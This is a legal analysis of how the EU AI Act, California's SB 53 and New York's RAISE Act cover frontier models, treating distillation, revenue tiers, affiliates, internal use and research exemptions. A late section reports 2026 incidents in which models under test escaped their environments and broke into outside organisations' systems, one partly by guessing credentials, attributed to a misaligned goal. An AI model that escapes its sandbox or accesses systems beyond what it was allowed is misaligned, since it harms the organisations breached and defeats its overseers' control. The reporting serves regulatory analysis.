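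In California, a single company that did both stages would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 and would clearly be a frontier developer. Splitting the same work between two unrelated companies may leave neither with a duty. Company A is below the threshold on any reading, because it used only 6 × 10^25 and did not do the second stage.

The third row of the table is closest to the statute's wording, since B has used A's model but hardly "used" A's computing power. It also has the oddest result, a frontier model that nobody has to report on. A court might prefer the second row for that reason. Until a court or the legislature decides, B cannot be sure whether it has to publish a transparency report.

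*More on SB 53* raises the reverse problem, that the original developer might have to answer for other people's changes. Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, and this requirement could be read to include versions made by strangers. The original developer of an open-weight model may not even know that such versions exist. The concern seems overstated, at least for New York. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the report before or when a frontier developer deploys the modified version. That most naturally means a version the developer releases itself, though one extra sentence in the statutes would remove the doubt.

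New York's original act made the buyer responsible if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The 2026 text omits that rule and defines a frontier developer by who trained the model. A buyer that does no training therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although a change of ownership requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement.

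### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own flagship models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. A company can also distill another company's model, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing with ChatGPT. Curl notes that a student can rival its teacher with far less training compute, which makes compute a less reliable measure of capability.

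The European guidelines require a developer that starts from an existing model's parameters to count the compute that produced them. A developer that distils a model can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but has to count the compute the teacher used to generate the training data if that data is private.

Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and has 400 billion active parameters. It generates one trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion active parameters, which trains on 25 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 7.5 × 10^24 operations and generating the data takes 8 × 10^23, for a total of 8.3 × 10^24 under the European rules. This total is below the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission would treat the student as an ordinary general-purpose model unless the Commission designated it. If the teacher's training counted, the student would be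 above both the European and American thresholds.

This may differ if the same company owns both models. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next. A company that distils its own systemic-risk model might therefore still have the heavier duties for the student model. The guidelines do not settle this, and they exclude the teacher model's compute whether or not the two count as the same model.

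SB 53 does not mention distillation. Its phrase about modifying a preceding foundation model fits a student model poorly, since the student has its own parameters and learns only from the teacher's outputs. The student in the example would almost certainly not be a frontier model under the California law. A developer that had trained the teacher would still be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a transparency report for the student.

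### New York's lost distillation clause

New York tried to regulate distilled models. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March 2025, covered any model a developer distilled from a frontier model, whatever the distilled model cost. Training the frontier model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute.

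The version that the legislature passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added a requirement that a distilled model's own compute cost exceed $5 million for it to count as a frontier model. The act measured this cost for the final training run, at average published cloud prices in the United States when training began. At the 2024 prices in Clark's estimate, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the minimum would have been somewhat below the European threshold. The student in the example would have cost about $5.2 million, just above the minimum.

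Two other definitions narrowed the clause. The act defined distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a clearly weaker model would not have counted, though the act did not specify how to compare the two. The duties also applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model under the act without becoming a large developer. The clause would mainly have affected companies that were already training very large models, by stopping them from leaving their distilled versions out of their safety protocols.

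The amendment of 27 March 2026 repealed the whole article containing the clause. The replacement relies on the 10^26 threshold alone, with no $5 million test and no definition of distillation. Cooley and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) both confirm that the definition no longer includes distilled models. The governor had signed the original act on 19 December 2025, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. It was due to take effect 90 days later, on about 19 March, so the clause may formally have been in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the act to 2027.

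Little evidence suggests that lawmakers rejected the clause on its merits. MultiState reports that the governor threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, and that the sponsor negotiated a compromise. New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model, which had never included distillation.

### The burden on ordinary fine-tuners

A company that modifies or distils a strong model starts with capability that another company paid for, and its own compute total may not reflect that capability. Curl warns that if SB 53 ignores the base model's compute, AI application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with limited oversight.

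But wider rules could cover companies that have little to do with frontier AI. Curl's example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a base model took more than 10^26 operations to train and all of them counted toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service, even if it added less than a millionth of the compute. Airbnb might argue that so small a change is not a "material" modification, but the statute lists fine-tuning as an example of one. It might also be unable to find out whether it was covered, since Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

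Imposing duties on every light modification would probably add little safety. A company that trains a model to handle booking complaints knows less about the model's dangerous capabilities than the original developer does, and its reports would mostly repeat the developer's. Regulators would also have to pick out the few important filings from many routine ones.

This objection is strong against a rule that adds up all earlier compute, but much weaker if the rule also sets a minimum for the modifier's own share. California could count both developers' compute toward the model's total but make the second developer a frontier developer only if it added at least, say, a third of the original amount. That would cover Developer B but not Airbnb. Curl instead proposes counting cumulative compute and limiting the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a substantial AI development business.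 That would also exempt Airbnb, but it would exempt a bank or retailer that retrained a model heavily too, and officials would have to decide what "substantial" means.

A minimum works less well for distillation. As the technique becomes more efficient, training a capable student takes less compute and is more likely to fall below any fixed minimum. Counting the teacher's compute would avoid this but could cover a very small student merely because its teacher was large. A developer may also be unable to find out how much compute went into someone else's teacher model. Testing what the student can do seems a better basis for regulation than its compute history, although this can be done only after training.

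California could address both problems in the first yearly review of its definitions, due by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026. By law, the department is to favour definitions that are simple to apply and let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it. Under the statute, the department can only make recommendations, so any change would need a new act of the legislature, although Curl wrote that the department can update the definition.

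## The $500 million revenue test in California and New York

California and New York impose some duties on every frontier developer, but most of the demanding ones apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

### What each tier has to do

The two statutes, as AGORA and the New York State Senate reproduce them, divide the duties in nearly the same way.

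| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
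| Public statements | No materially false claims about catastrophic risk | Also none about following their own safety framework |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Staff who raise concerns (California only) | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
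| Registration (New York only) | No duty | File an ownership disclosure every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs |

Fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that never published a transparency report would break the law, but neither statute sets a penalty for that developer. The law firm Davis Polk points out the same gap in New York's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Both statutes preserve remedies under other laws, so a state might be able to act that way, and a California employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. Apart from these remedies, the rules for smaller developers depend mostly on their willingness to comply.

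### How the figure arose

The revenue test was added late to SB 53. In early July 2025 the bill covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and its findings stated that this threshold captured only highly resourced developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then deleted that finding and added a second condition, gross revenue above $100 million. Its staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the change was meant to spare smaller start-ups, and cites an expert group convened by the governor, which had concluded that compute works best as an initial filter. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had used it that month in its own proposal for transparency rules.

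At that stage, a developer with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties. In September the bill's author raised the figure to $500 million and created the lighter tier for frontier developers below it. This relieved companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million of the heavier duties, but restored some duties for frontier developers below $100 million. By September the bill also counted affiliates' revenue, which the July wording had not. The committee's later *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no reason for choosing $500 million.

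New York's original test was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The amendment of March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group with the heavier duties. For example, a start-up that has spent $150 million on training and sold $50 million of services would have been a large developer under the old test but is not under the new one. A company can also stop being a large developer under the new test if its annual revenue falls, which could not happen under the old test because total past spending never falls.

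New York made the switch to be consistent with California. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul made the amendments a condition of approving the act. Consistency is a reasonable aim because it spares companies from working out their status twice, but it doesn't show that revenue identifies dangerous developers better than spending on compute does.

### Revenue from any source

Gross revenue is a company's income before subtracting costs, so a developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still count as large. Neither statute limits the test to revenue from AI or from sales within the state. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Almost all of them are unaffected because they do not train frontier models. But a supermarket chain that did train one would immediately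 face the heavier duties because of its grocery sales.

Money from investors is not revenue under ordinary accounting rules. A start-up that sells $2 billion of shares but has no customers therefore falls in the lighter tier, however much it spends on training. A nonprofit laboratory with a $600 million grant might be in the heavier tier, because American accounting rules generally treat donations to a nonprofit as revenue. Neither statute defines "gross revenues", so a court would not have to follow those rules.

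The statutes are also unclear about how to add up a group's revenue when its members sell to each other. Suppose a developer earns $250 million and its parent earns $300 million, of which $100 million is the developer's payment for cloud computing. Adding the two figures gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within a group, would show $450 million. The statutory word "collectively" fits either method.

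### The time lag

Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing developer takes on the heavier duties late. Suppose a company with no affiliates has revenue of $300 million in 2026, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in February 2027, and has revenue of $1.2 billion in 2027. It is a frontier developer from the start of training, but because its 2026 revenue was below $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028, about eleven months after training the model. If it earned $100 million a month in 2027, it would reach $500 million at the end of May and remain in the lighter tier for another seven months.

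If the company released the model in June 2027, its transparency report would have to list the model's languages and intended uses but would not have to summarize the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. The company might never publish such a summary, because large frontier developers must do so only when they release a new or substantially modified model. From January 2028, the company would need a safety framework that covers the model, and it would be due immediately because neither statute sets a grace period. In New York, the company would also need a disclosure statement on file before it could continue operating the model.

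The lag also applies when revenue falls. A company whose revenue drops from $600 million in 2028 to $400 million in 2029 would still have the heavier duties until January 2030.

Using last year's revenue lets a developer find out early in January which duties it will have for the rest of the year, whereas a test based on current revenue could change its status in the middle of a training run. But the field can change a lot in the following eleven months. A legislature could shorten the lag and keep most of the certainty by using revenue from the previous four quarters and checking it again when a developer releases a frontier model.

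### Affiliates and control

Both statutes define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. This covers parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. A company with $50 billion in sales would therefore still meet the revenue test if it moved its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales of its own.

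Neither statute defines "control". American securities regulations, which define an affiliate almost as these statutes do, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. A court might well adopt that definition, but neither statute requires it to.

The securities definition sets no fixed percentage of shares at which a minority investor has control. Suppose a cloud company with revenue of $100 billion owns 30% of a developer that earns $200 million. If the cloud company has no say in how the developer is run, the developer's total stays at $200 million and it is in the lighter tier. If the cloud company can appoint most of the board, its revenue counts too, and the developer is large. Control is harder to judge when an investor can veto the annual budget or is the developer's only supplier of chips. New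 York's disclosure statement would help officials judge these cases, because a privately held developer has to list every owner of 5% or more. But only large frontier developers have to file one, so a company that concludes it has no affiliates, and is therefore not large, does not have to provide the information needed to check that conclusion.

Two companies can also be under common control because one person controls both. Elon Musk's xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3 in February 2025, and its own AI sales in 2024 were probably well below $500 million. Musk also controlled the social network X, which had billions of dollars in revenue. If SB 53 had been in force then, X's revenue would have made xAI a large frontier developer. The two companies merged in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026, so xAI's status under the law no longer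 depends on Musk's control of two separate companies.

The revenue total for a **joint venture** depends on who controls it. Suppose two companies, with revenues of $400 million and $300 million, each own half of a new laboratory that has no sales. If both companies control it, the total is $700 million and the laboratory counts as large. If neither does, because each can only block the other, the total is zero. New York may still be able to count both owners' revenue, because its definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups of persons "acting in concert", and officials could argue that the two owners jointly trained the model. The AI chapter of California's SB 53 does not define "person".

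A government that funds a developer without controlling it is not an affiliate. If a government does control a developer, it is unclear whether its tax receipts would count as gross revenue. New York's definition suggests they would not, because it lists individuals, various kinds of company and "any other nongovernmental organization". A state-owned oil company that controlled a developer is a harder case, since it is a corporation but arguably not a nongovernmental one. The act separately exempts Empire AI, New York's publicly backed research computing consortium.

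The statutes can be read in two ways on when an acquired developer takes on the heavier duties. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue buys a small frontier developer in June. The most natural reading is that the duties begin when the sale closes, because the developer then has an affiliate whose revenue in the preceding year exceeded $500 million. But one could also read the statutes as counting only companies that were already affiliates in the year they earned the revenue, which would delay the change until the next January or later.

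### Who is in the lighter tier

It is hard to name a developer that has crossed 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts placed only a few models above the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's own revenue is far above $500 million, and xAI exceeds that amount when its affiliates' revenue is included. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which are large companies or belong to one. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful of models above 10^26. These counts rely heavily on outside estimates of compute, so they could miss a less prominent developer above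 the threshold.

The companies most likely to fall in the lighter tier are research companies that have raised a lot of money before selling much. By July 2025, the American start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had each raised at least $2 billion while earning little or nothing. At Clark's 2024 prices, including his allowance for failed runs, $2 billion would pay for about 19 training runs of 10^26 operations. Neither company had published a compute total for a model by then, so they are candidates only because of their funding.

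The number of developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold will probably grow as computing becomes cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and it seems unlikely that all of their developers will have revenue above $500 million.

### Company size and model risk

The main objection to the revenue test is that revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Out of Control argues that if California worries about what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do, the same model is no safer when a small company trains it. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, similarly urged the Assembly committee to make SB 53 "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted the governor's expert group, which had called general thresholds based on company size undesirable because they can miss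 small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and can cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 mostly avoids the second of these problems, because a company's revenue matters only if it trains a frontier model. A bank that is only experimenting with AI has no duties under the law. DeepSeek is also a weak example against the revenue test. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that its latest models in October 2025 fell below the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought them under SB 53. The objection is much stronger for a well-funded start-up that crosses 10^26 operations, because only the revenue test then exempts it from publishing a safety framework.

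A revenue threshold also creates a cliff. A frontier developer whose annual revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on all the obligations of the heavier tier the following January, along with the risk of fines. *Out of Control* compares this to French rules that begin at fifty employees and distort how firms grow, and Brookings reports concern that companies might structure their operations to stay below $500 million. In Illinois, crossing the same threshold adds a further obligation to pay for an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

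The argument for the test is that compliance has fixed costs. A safety framework, regular risk assessments and the staff to manage them take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's. If every frontier developer had to bear those costs, the law could protect established companies from new competitors. Out of Control accepts this as a practical case for the exemption but considers it inconsistent with the bill's purpose. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic added that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is true in general, but it does not justify the revenue test, because every company in the lighter tier has already trained a model above 10^26 operations.

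The compute threshold also provides much of the protection for start-ups. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier version of the bill, put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage start-up. Clark's estimate of $69 million to $104 million is similar. A three-person company is therefore exempt whatever its revenue, and the revenue test mostly benefits companies that can already spend tens of millions of dollars on one model. Some of them may still struggle with the heavier duties, but one that has raised $2 billion could surely afford to write a safety framework.

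### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to the large companies developing the most powerful systems, and that the characteristics of a single model should not decide who is covered. It does not defend using revenue to identify those companies.

They first argue that training compute is a weak guide to capability. Their main example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. They expect the problem to grow as companies automate their research. A developer might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train an equally capable successor below it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor counts,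 and states might decide differently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks are not tied to any particular model. An insider could sabotage the systems a company uses to keep its models safe, or someone could steal the research secrets behind several models at once. Dangerous behaviour may also first appear during training, before anyone can evaluate the finished model. Rules about a company's procedures can cover all of these risks. They point out that American law has long regulated companies this way in insurance and finance, where risky products change quickly.

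SB 53 already requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover its internal governance, its security and its own use of its models. But a company has none of these duties until it starts training a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a trigger such as a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute. This trigger is closer to the test New York repealed than to the one it adopted.

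The two approaches can give opposite results. The table compares current law in California and New York with a hypothetical rule covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Developer | Largest model | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Present law | Spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research start-up with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
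| Retail chain with a small AI team | 1.2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $300 million | Heavier duties | Not covered |
| Established AI company with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $2 billion | No duties | Covered |
| Start-up that distils other companies' models | 10^25 | $20 million | $50 million | No duties | Not covered |

The spending rule seems clearly better for the first and third developers, which both do large-scale frontier research. It is worse for the retail chain, which has trained a frontier model. Neither rule covers the last start-up, although distillation might give it a very capable model. Under a spending rule, officials would also have to decide whether AI research includes designing chips or improving a shopping site's recommendations, and private companies rarely publish their research spending. These problems may be manageable, since Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate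 that only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems, few enough for a regulator to examine each one's accounts.

Their argument therefore supports basing the trigger on the company but gives little support for using revenue as the measure. Each year, California must consider whether its definition of "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers, and a start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI is well resourced even if it has no sales. The state could cover it by applying the heavier duties to any frontier developer that exceeds either $500 million in revenue or a set amount of AI spending. The retail chain would keep its duties, and small companies with modest budgets would still be exempt.

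## Release, internal use and research exemptions in Europe and the United States

A developer can train a model with ten times the EU's threshold compute and still have no duties under the AI Act, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers that place a model on the EU market. California has no such condition, and New York requires only some connection with the state. The difference matters most for models that companies use only internally, which are often their most capable. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

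### What counts as placing on the market

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's examples include a download, a cloud service, a mobile app, a chatbot on a website and an API, which lets customers' software use the model. The developer's location makes no difference. A company in San Francisco or Beijing that opens its API to European customers becomes a provider and normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before doing so.

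This condition fits awkwardly with the duty to notify the Commission around the start of training. Suppose two companies each begin training a model that will take 5 × 10^25 operations. One plans to sell its model in Europe and notifies the Commission within two weeks. The other plans to use its model only in its own offices in California, so it is not yet a provider and seems to have nothing to notify. If it decides a year later to sell the model in Europe, the Commission will learn of that model a year after it learned of the competitor's.

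### Developers that exclude the EU market

A developer can become a provider without selling anything in Europe itself. Suppose an American developer licenses its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into accounting software that it sells in Germany. Once the software goes on sale there, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market and the American developer as the provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the use of its model in products meant for the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead.

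Under the rule, every model used in the EU has a responsible provider, but that provider may be unable to comply. The Canadian company did not train the model and may not know what data or how much compute went into it. If the model carries systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate it and protect parameters that may be stored on the American developer's servers. The company would probably need the developer's help, but a developer that has excluded the EU has little reason to provide it.

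The guidelines do not specify what makes an exclusion clear enough. A sentence in the licence might be enough, or the developer might also have to block European users. A developer that relied on such a sentence while knowingly serving European customers would have a weak case.

Anyone in Europe can download an open-weight model, even if its licence excludes Europeans. Under the guidelines, a free and open-source licence has to let anyone use the model, so a licence with that exclusion would probably not qualify. A European company that built a product on the model anyway would then become its provider, without the documentation exemption that normally applies to open-source models, and would also be breaking the licence.

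### The case for covering internal use

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as an interface and tools. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a provider that "puts into service" a system, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The simplest argument against covering internal models is that the legislature included own use for systems but not for models.

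Pistillo answers with recital 97, part of the Act's preamble. Under this recital, a provider that integrates its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Suppose a company uses its own unreleased model to build a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself, and gives it to its engineers in Paris. The company has put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, so the model duties would apply even though no customer has used the model. Most serious internal uses would also involve integrating the model into a system, because a model can do little for a company until someone connects it to tools and data.

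Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that "commercial activity" includes a company's use of a model in its own business. The EU's deforestation regulation defines a similar phrase this way. But he concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

Pistillo's remaining argument is that excluding internal general-purpose models would make the Act inconsistent, because it could still cover a company's internal use of a narrow, less capable system but not its use of a more powerful model. That result would be strange but perhaps intended, since a legal commentary he cites describes the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems.

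### Where that case is weakest

Pistillo's argument depends mainly on recital 97, which is weak support because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let them override the articles. Pistillo himself applies this principle to reject a broad research exemption that recital 109 seems to offer. His use of recital 97 is easier to defend because the recital explains a term without contradicting an article. A court could still find, however, that his reading adds a case the legislature left out of Article 2.

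Recital 97 also contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing the model on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

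A model that a bank uses to decide on loans affects people's rights, so the exception would not apply. A coding agent that maintains a company's public chatbot is probably essential to a service. A model that designs experiments for the company's next model is a harder case, because no customer depends on those experiments yet and human researchers could do the same work more slowly. Pistillo describes this use as important and potentially concerning, because AI systems that improve their successors could make those successors harder to understand and control.

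Recital 97 also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests that the legislature did not mean the exception for internal processes to apply to them. A company could reply that the "relevant" obligations are those of a provider, and that it is not a provider until it places the model on the market. The first reading seems better for a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use, but the wording allows both.

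The argument is weaker still for a model that stays outside Europe. The coding agent in Paris was in service because the company supplied it for use in the EU, which would not be the case if only engineers in California used it. Pistillo points to a separate rule for foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which might apply if the California engineers sent the agent's research results to colleagues in Paris. But that rule concerns systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A company that uses a model only for research in California, and shares none of the output with Europe, is therefore probably outside the Act whatever the model's training compute.

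### The two research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 keeps other systems used for research within the Act and treats product-oriented research separately. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and its description of product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process.

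He draws two tests from this, based on the scale of the research and its purpose. They would exclude small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that a company uses to make its training chips more efficient.

Neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges, and a limit in tonnes has no obvious equivalent for AI. By contrast, the preamble to the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is also hard to establish, because a method that begins as basic research may become part of the next commercial model. These doubts matter less for a model that a company also sells, since scientific research is then not its sole purpose.

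Article 2(8) is broader but temporary. It excludes research, testing and development, including work on commercial products, until someone places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads it as ending when a company first deploys the system internally, but other lawyers might say it lasts until public release.

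The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties for advanced models run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. This is hard to reconcile with an exclusion for development before release. The two could both hold if a provider that places a model on the market must have managed its risks throughout development, while a company that never does so is exempt. But then nobody can be sure during training whether the duties apply, because that depends on whether the company later places the model on the market.

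### California covers training, with or without release

SB 53 avoids most of these problems because training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the model. SB 53 also explicitly mentions internal use in the duties of large frontier developers, whereas Pistillo notes that the AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers such use.

Some Californian duties still depend on release. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Because the duties on internal use depend on the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with no sales could use a frontier model internally for years without having to assess or publish anything about it. Such a start-up is more likely than an established company to keep its model in-house,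 since it has no customers to serve.

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It therefore covers an unreleased model partly developed in Manhattan, but not one developed and used entirely in California.

### How far the state laws reach

It is unclear how much activity in New York is enough for the act to apply. A model might count as partly "developed" there if one engineer works on its training code from Brooklyn. It might be "operating" there whenever a New York resident sends it a question, wherever the servers are, or only when the servers are in the state. If a New York bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers in the state, the model is operating in New York on either reading, although its developer may have done nothing there. The state office that administers the act could answer some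 of these questions in its rules.

SB 53 has no location test. Read literally, it covers a Texas company that does no business in California and a Chinese company whose users are all in China. A court would probably not apply it that broadly. California courts generally presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct entirely outside the state, and a court also needs a sufficient connection with a company before it can hear a case against it.

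Selling a model in California would usually supply that connection. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The decision helps California defend rules tied to sales in the state, but it gives less support to SB 53's rules on internal use. Suppose the Texas company sells an old model in California and uses a much stronger one only in its Texas offices. California could argue that the company accepted its laws by doing business there, and the company could answer that the state is regulating Texas research unconnected to its California sales.

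Foreign developers raise the same legal questions, and enforcement against them is harder. If a Chinese developer has no staff or assets in the United States, California may win a penalty but be unable to collect it. The uncertainty matters much less for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all headquartered in California.

The table applies these rules to a large frontier developer's model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. New York's duties begin in 2027.

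| Use of the model | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale through an API in all three places | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Staff in California use it for research and share no output with Europe | Probably not covered | Covered, but no transparency report | Not covered |
| Staff in California and Paris use it to maintain a public chatbot | Probably covered | Covered, but no transparency report | Not covered |
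| Staff in California and New York develop it and never release it | Probably not covered | Covered, but no transparency report | Covered, but no transparency report |
| A company with no business in California trains and uses it only in Texas | Probably not covered | Covered by the wording, but probably beyond the state's reach | Not covered |

### Models that escaped their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models that companies were testing entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials, according to Soares.

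The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the breach of Hugging Face to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. None of these requires a public release, so the incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment, as Euronews noted in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

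By 21 September the Commission had sent providers a first round of formal requests for information about security, independent testing and monitoring after release, according to Soares. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported the demand by 9 October. That day the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on losses of control.

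Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company. A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, although Euronews had reported in October that the EU was "investigating" both. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

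### Whether the research exclusion protects the companies

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

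The answer may depend on whether and when the company released the model it was testing. If the model was already released in the EU, Article 2(8) offers little protection, because it excludes only testing before release. If the company released the model after the incident, the Commission can rely on its view that the duties cover the whole lifecycle. The companies' argument is strongest for a model that they never released or used internally outside tests. Article 2(6) would probably not help in any of these cases, because testing a model that a company intends to sell serves its product.

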